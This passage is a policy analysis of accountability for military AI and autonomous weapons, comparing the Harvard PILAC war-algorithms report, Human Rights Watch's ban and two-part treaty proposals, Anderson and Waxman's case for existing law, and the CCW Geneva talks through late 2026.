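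In the convoy case, independent monitors could have asked how often the software changed and who tested each version, if the air force had let them in. A code of conduct might have committed the air force to testing every retrained version before using it. Nobody could have enforced the code in court, but critics could have cited it as a standard. States could go further and make and enforce their own rules for war algorithms, at home and abroad. The authors describe this as a relatively formal option.

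Technical design could turn some of these commitments into code. The drones might run only software versions that had passed their tests, and they might store the images, score and software version behind every strike. Blum and her co-authors mention making algorithms as auditable as possible. Good records would also help with the other two routes, because they could show which precautions were feasible and what the engineers knew. Heller makes a similar point about digital trails and logs, quoting a report that Bo co-wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI (2022) treats state and individual responsibility as complementary ways to prevent an accountability gap.

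In their *Lawfare* article, Blum and colleagues also suggest "community self-regulation among technologists". A professional body might forbid its members to build weapons that retrain without supervision, but the air force could still hire engineers who were not members.

The authors see problems with softer measures. They expect social pressure on governments to remain vital, at least where governments respond to it, but warn that some existing initiatives are poorly informed and that many serve ideological or commercial interests. Some of these initiatives may still have considerable influence because there is so little formal regulation. Even good scrutiny would not compensate the convoy's families or convict anyone. Human Rights Watch thinks victims are entitled to see those responsible punished, so it would hardly count such scrutiny as accountability.

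### The authors' verdict

In the report's 2016 conclusion, Blum and her co-authors call individual responsibility and remedies against states vital, but observe that both are "relatively rare" in practice. They think the two do not seem sufficient, even together, to address the concerns about war algorithms, "at least not until we better understand what is at issue". They therefore recommend pursuing softer mechanisms alongside the formal ones. PILAC published a later paper by Lewis and Sweeney in January 2025, but it does not state Blum's view.

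One reason for the verdict is that states can't be relied on to enforce the rules against one another, even where the rules are adequate. In December 2015, states failed to muster enough political support for a new forum on compliance with IHL. Blum and her co-authors acknowledge that this can be interpreted in several ways, but they think it at least suggests that states lack the political will to expose their compliance to more scrutiny.

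Their other reason is that control over these systems is spread across many people and machines. The Nuremberg tribunal held that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The authors think that principle may become increasingly hard to reconcile with software that learns.

The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction over Flight 655 and never admitted fault, although there was no doubt whose ship had fired. Heller's arguments cast some doubt on the point about distributed control, since one of the many people involved may have known enough to be guilty, and honest mistakes also go unpunished when no software is involved. But the convoy's families would still have no one to prosecute. Weak enforcement is also a problem for scrutiny governance, because states that would not support a compliance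 forum are unlikely to open their targeting software to outside monitors. Engineers can adopt codes of conduct without the agreement of states, but they cannot make an air force hand over its records.

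## How the report differs from the call for a treaty ban

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues for a preemptive ban and replies to 16 objections. The organisation wrote it with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, its partner on the 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. They wanted a treaty against developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for how far humans must direct the use of force, and states still dispute what it requires.

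### The case for a preemptive ban

The legal argument for a ban is that machines could not reliably meet IHL's tests. People distinguish a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier by reading tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context. A commander decides whether the expected civilian harm is excessive by weighing it against a military advantage that may change from hour to hour. The usual standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and Human Rights Watch doubted that software could meet it in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

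Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who defend the weapons' legality, answered in 2013 that people would still make these judgments, only sometimes earlier. In their view, an officer who sends a drone to patrol a road for rocket launchers weighs the risk to civilians when approving the patrol at dawn. Human Rights Watch replies that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack. If a launcher parks beside a crowded market at ten o'clock, nobody weighs the harm to the shoppers. This reply is strong for a patrol that lasts several hours, but much weaker for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, where little is likely to change after the crew switches it on.

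In Harvard Law School PILAC's executive summary of their report, Blum and her co-authors describe the campaign as believing that such weapons will never be able to comply with IHL. Human Rights Watch was more careful in December 2016, writing that the weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably". Part of its reasoning is now dated, because it assumed that programmers must tell a machine in advance what to do, which is less true of software that learns from examples. But such software is also harder to predict, and the organisation also objected to unpredictability.

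Human Rights Watch's moral argument is that a machine, however accurate, should not decide to end a life because it cannot understand the value of one. The group connects this to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which people whom no specific rule covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". As evidence of public conscience, it cites a 2015 survey in which 56 percent of 1,002 respondents from 54 countries opposed the weapons. The survey averaged fewer than twenty people per country, so it is weak evidence of what people worldwide believe.

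Campaigners also feared that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and fight, since a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers. But Human Rights Watch itself points out, when arguing that armies would lose little from a ban, that remotely controlled drones already keep soldiers out of danger. Its argument about an arms race is better. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and would be cheap to mass-produce.

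The last argument is that a ban would prevent the accountability gap by keeping the weapons out of arsenals. Human Rights Watch adds that the treaty could make anyone who broke it responsible for what the weapon did. A prosecutor would then presumably have to prove only that an officer used a prohibited weapon, not that the officer foresaw the deaths. This would work only against people whose states had accepted the treaty or whom some court could otherwise try.

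Human Rights Watch rejected regulation as a substitute for a ban. Some critics had suggested allowing the weapons only in places such as deserts, where few civilians would be at risk. The organisation noted that defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, had made the same argument. Armies then used these munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

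Human Rights Watch replied to critics who thought a ban premature that governments rarely give up a technology once they have invested heavily in it. Its main precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had deployed such weapons. The protocol shows that a preemptive ban is possible, but it covered one narrow kind of device, while autonomy is a feature that armies can add to almost any weapon.

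### The case for existing law

Kenneth Anderson, who later reviewed the 2016 report for *Lawfare*, was already one of the best-known opponents of a ban. In 2013 Anderson and Matthew Waxman, another American law professor, published a paper subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". They thought states should adapt the existing law of war to autonomous weapons as the technology developed.

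In their view, existing law can prohibit one use of a weapon and allow another without a new treaty. Suppose a navy buys a drone that can recognise warships but often mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft. In the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons, the navy's lawyers might approve it for the open ocean and forbid it near a fishing port. A commander who sent it to the port anyway would risk breaking the ordinary rules on distinguishing military from civilian targets and on taking precautions. In a 2014 article with Daniel Reisner, Anderson and Waxman gave similar examples of uses where few civilians are present, including attacks on isolated desert targets and the interception of rockets.

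On accountability, they argued that it would be wrong to "sacrifice real-world gains consisting of reduced battlefield harm" just so there is always a human to blame. If an autonomous weapon killed ten civilians where soldiers would have killed thirty, a ban would result in twenty more deaths. Human Rights Watch, which quotes the passage, replies by pointing to deterrence and redress for victims. Those are good reasons to value accountability, but they do not establish how many additional deaths would be acceptable to preserve it.

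Anderson and Waxman described proportionality as partly technical, because it requires predicting civilian harm, and partly ethical, because it requires deciding how much weight to give that harm. Human Rights Watch takes this as a concession, since many people would object to a machine making ethical judgments. Anderson and Waxman could answer that a human sets the weights and the machine only applies them, but that raises the problem of the market at ten o'clock again.

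The strongest objection to relying on existing law is that each state decides for itself whether its weapons are lawful, usually in secret. In 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a process for reviewing new weapons. It knew of no state that had disclosed a review rejecting a weapon, or that had stopped developing a weapon because it failed review. States do not have to publish their reviews, so some rejections may have gone unreported. IHL also mostly governs how armies use weapons, so it does little to stop companies from developing them and selling them to less scrupulous governments.

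A ban has a serious weakness too, because it binds only the states that join, and those best able to build autonomous weapons have the most reason to stay out. If the weapons turned out to be more accurate than soldiers, the states that obeyed the ban would give up a way to protect civilians. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes a version of this argument in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, where he calls most proposed restrictions well intentioned but often ill informed, and likely to put more lives at risk.

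Human Rights Watch answers that semi-autonomous weapons, which a human must authorise to fire, can be just as precise. It also argues that the stigma of a ban influences states that never sign. Both replies have some merit, but neither does much to address an army's need for weapons that keep working after the enemy jams its communications.

### Where Blum and her co-authors stand

Blum and her co-authors side with neither the "ban" camp nor the "regulate" camp. They call the contrast between the two "overly simplistic", because many thoughtful contributors fit neither. They also think the categories have fundamental flaws, mainly because nobody agrees on what states are supposed to ban or regulate. For example, someone might want to prohibit drones that hunt people but permit guns that shoot down missiles. Whether that person favours banning autonomous weapons or regulating them depends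 on whether the guns count as autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch addressed this point when replying to states and other critics, not to Blum. It said that disarmament talks usually settle the detailed definition last. States working on the Convention on Cluster Munitions first committed to prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and argued until the final negotiations about which ones did. This is a fair point about procedure, but diplomats in those talks could point to an existing cluster bomb, whereas in 2016 most states that had taken a public position described fully autonomous weapons as not yet existing.

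The authors were also undecided about what machines would be able to do. In the report's conclusion, which PILAC published separately, they list four judgments that IHL requires and say it is not clear whether algorithms will be capable of making them:

- **Doubt about civilian status.** Software can report that it is 70 percent confident a man is a fighter, but somebody has to decide whether a 30 percent chance of error is enough doubt to presume that he is a civilian.
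- **Excessive harm.** There is no common unit in which to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, or a family against a bridge.
- **Perfidy.** A machine would have to avoid inviting an enemy's trust in order to exploit it, for example by faking a surrender.
- **Imperative necessity.** A machine would have to tell whether war "imperatively" demands the destruction of a house or the house is merely inconvenient, perhaps because it blocks a tank's view.

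The list draws on a Swiss government paper about autonomous weapons, and the authors extend it to other war algorithms. Doubt about whether someone is a civilian can matter for software that sorts detainees, for example. Human Rights Watch was confident that machines would fail at judgments like these, while Anderson and Waxman did not want to ban the weapons on that assumption. Blum and her co-authors say only that nobody has authoritatively determined whether machines can make such judgments. Their caution has held up better than a firm prediction about technology would have, but it does little to help a government decide what to buy.

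Blum and her co-authors are closer to Anderson and Waxman on existing law, though less sure that it is sufficient. The report never opposes a treaty, but they thought states were unlikely to agree on binding rules soon, which is partly why they recommended softer measures in the meantime.

### From a ban to a two-part treaty

The campaign's demand has since changed. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch also wrote with the clinic, calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch and the clinic are seeking this treaty with the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, which has 270 member groups.

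The proposed treaty would cover every system that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor data. It would prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. All other systems would have to remain under meaningful human control. For example, operators would need to understand how their systems work, and the treaty would limit where and for how long the systems could run. A general duty to keep human control over the use of force would close loopholes. The treaty would apply to police forces as well as armies.

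The treaty demanded in 2025 would in some ways go further than the ban demanded in 2016. The ban would not have covered weapons that stayed under meaningful human control. The treaty would regulate those too, and it would prohibit weapons that target people even if an operator supervised them closely. Human Rights Watch gives "digital dehumanization" as a reason, meaning that a system reduces people to data points when it identifies them by proxies such as weight, heat or sound.

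The new position supports the criticism by Blum and her co-authors that "ban" and "regulate" are poor names for two camps, because the leading advocates of a ban now want both. The underlying disagreement remains, since Human Rights Watch still wants new binding prohibitions and some governments do not.

| | What the rules should cover | When to act | Legal instrument | View of existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
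| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | Weapons without meaningful human control | Before anyone fields them | Treaty ban | Inadequate |
| Human Rights Watch, 2025 | All weapons that select and engage targets from sensor data | As soon as possible | Treaty that prohibits some and regulates others | Inadequate |
| Anderson and Waxman | Particular uses of autonomous weapons | As the technology develops | Existing law, gradually adapted | Largely adequate |
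| Blum and her co-authors | War algorithms, including those outside weapons | Now, alongside any treaty talks | Existing law and softer measures, with new rules possible | Addresses many concerns but may not be sufficient |

### The Geneva talks since 2016

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

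Blum and her co-authors had predicted slow progress on binding rules because many states lacked technical knowledge, governments did not want to share secret technology, and there was no agreed definition. They also expected that uncertainty about who would gain most from the weapons, and for how long, would keep hindering talks. They thought the effort might turn out like attempts to regulate cyber warfare.

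One of those obstacles is now much smaller. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called the version in the July draft "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Blum and her co-authors could no longer say, as they did in 2016, that a general legal analysis must wait until states agree on what they are discussing.

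However, the agreement is looser than it looks. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final text requires only that they operate together. Modern forces link many sensors and computers, and which of them finds or confirms a target may change from one attack to the next. The same radar might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon in one attack but not in another. Because the description depends on what a combination can do, states might also have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended and expects the question to come up again in any negotiation.

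The definition also keeps the focus on weapons, which was the other part of the 2016 complaint. SIPRI observed that an earlier draft would not cover AI systems that only inform targeting decisions. The September wording probably doesn't cover them either when a human approves each strike, though it might cover some as components of a larger network.

The experts' drafts take up some of the accountability problems that Blum and her co-authors raised. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability. It says states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets, which would have applied to the retrained drones that struck the convoy of buses. It also requires states to have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents,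 but these are internal, so an air force could still keep its records from outsiders. The July 2026 draft added traceability and explainability, which would help investigators reconstruct an attack.

The ICRC considered that draft a sufficient basis for negotiation but wanted more in the eventual treaty. The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer included an earlier provision limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC illustrated the risk with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still has the bus on its target list may strike it after the soldiers have left. The ICRC warned that without such limits the text risked merely restating IHL. States could therefore agree on a definition and a long list of rules while adding little to existing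 law.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states backed the draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025 and more than 70 did a year later. At the midpoint of the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is the campaign's own figure, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating binding rules.

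After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead, so the official agenda now also combines the two sides of the old division between banning and regulating.

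The 2016 forecast has therefore held for ten years, although it was cautious and had no date. Its explanation now looks weaker. States agreed on a definition in September and still would not commit to binding rules eleven weeks later, so the lack of a definition can hardly have been the main obstacle by then. AFP attributes the resistance to countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, and do not want to be constrained. That is close to the authors' point about military advantage, but these governments may be less uncertain about who will benefit than the authors supposed.

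The consensus rule gave those countries a veto. Human Rights Watch had already recommended in 2025 that states negotiate in a forum that decides by voting, where a majority could adopt a treaty over those countries' objections. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that refused to join it. AFP reported in September that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026). Their use has weakened the case for a preemptive ban. A treaty could still prohibit these weapons, but armies would have to give up ones they already own.
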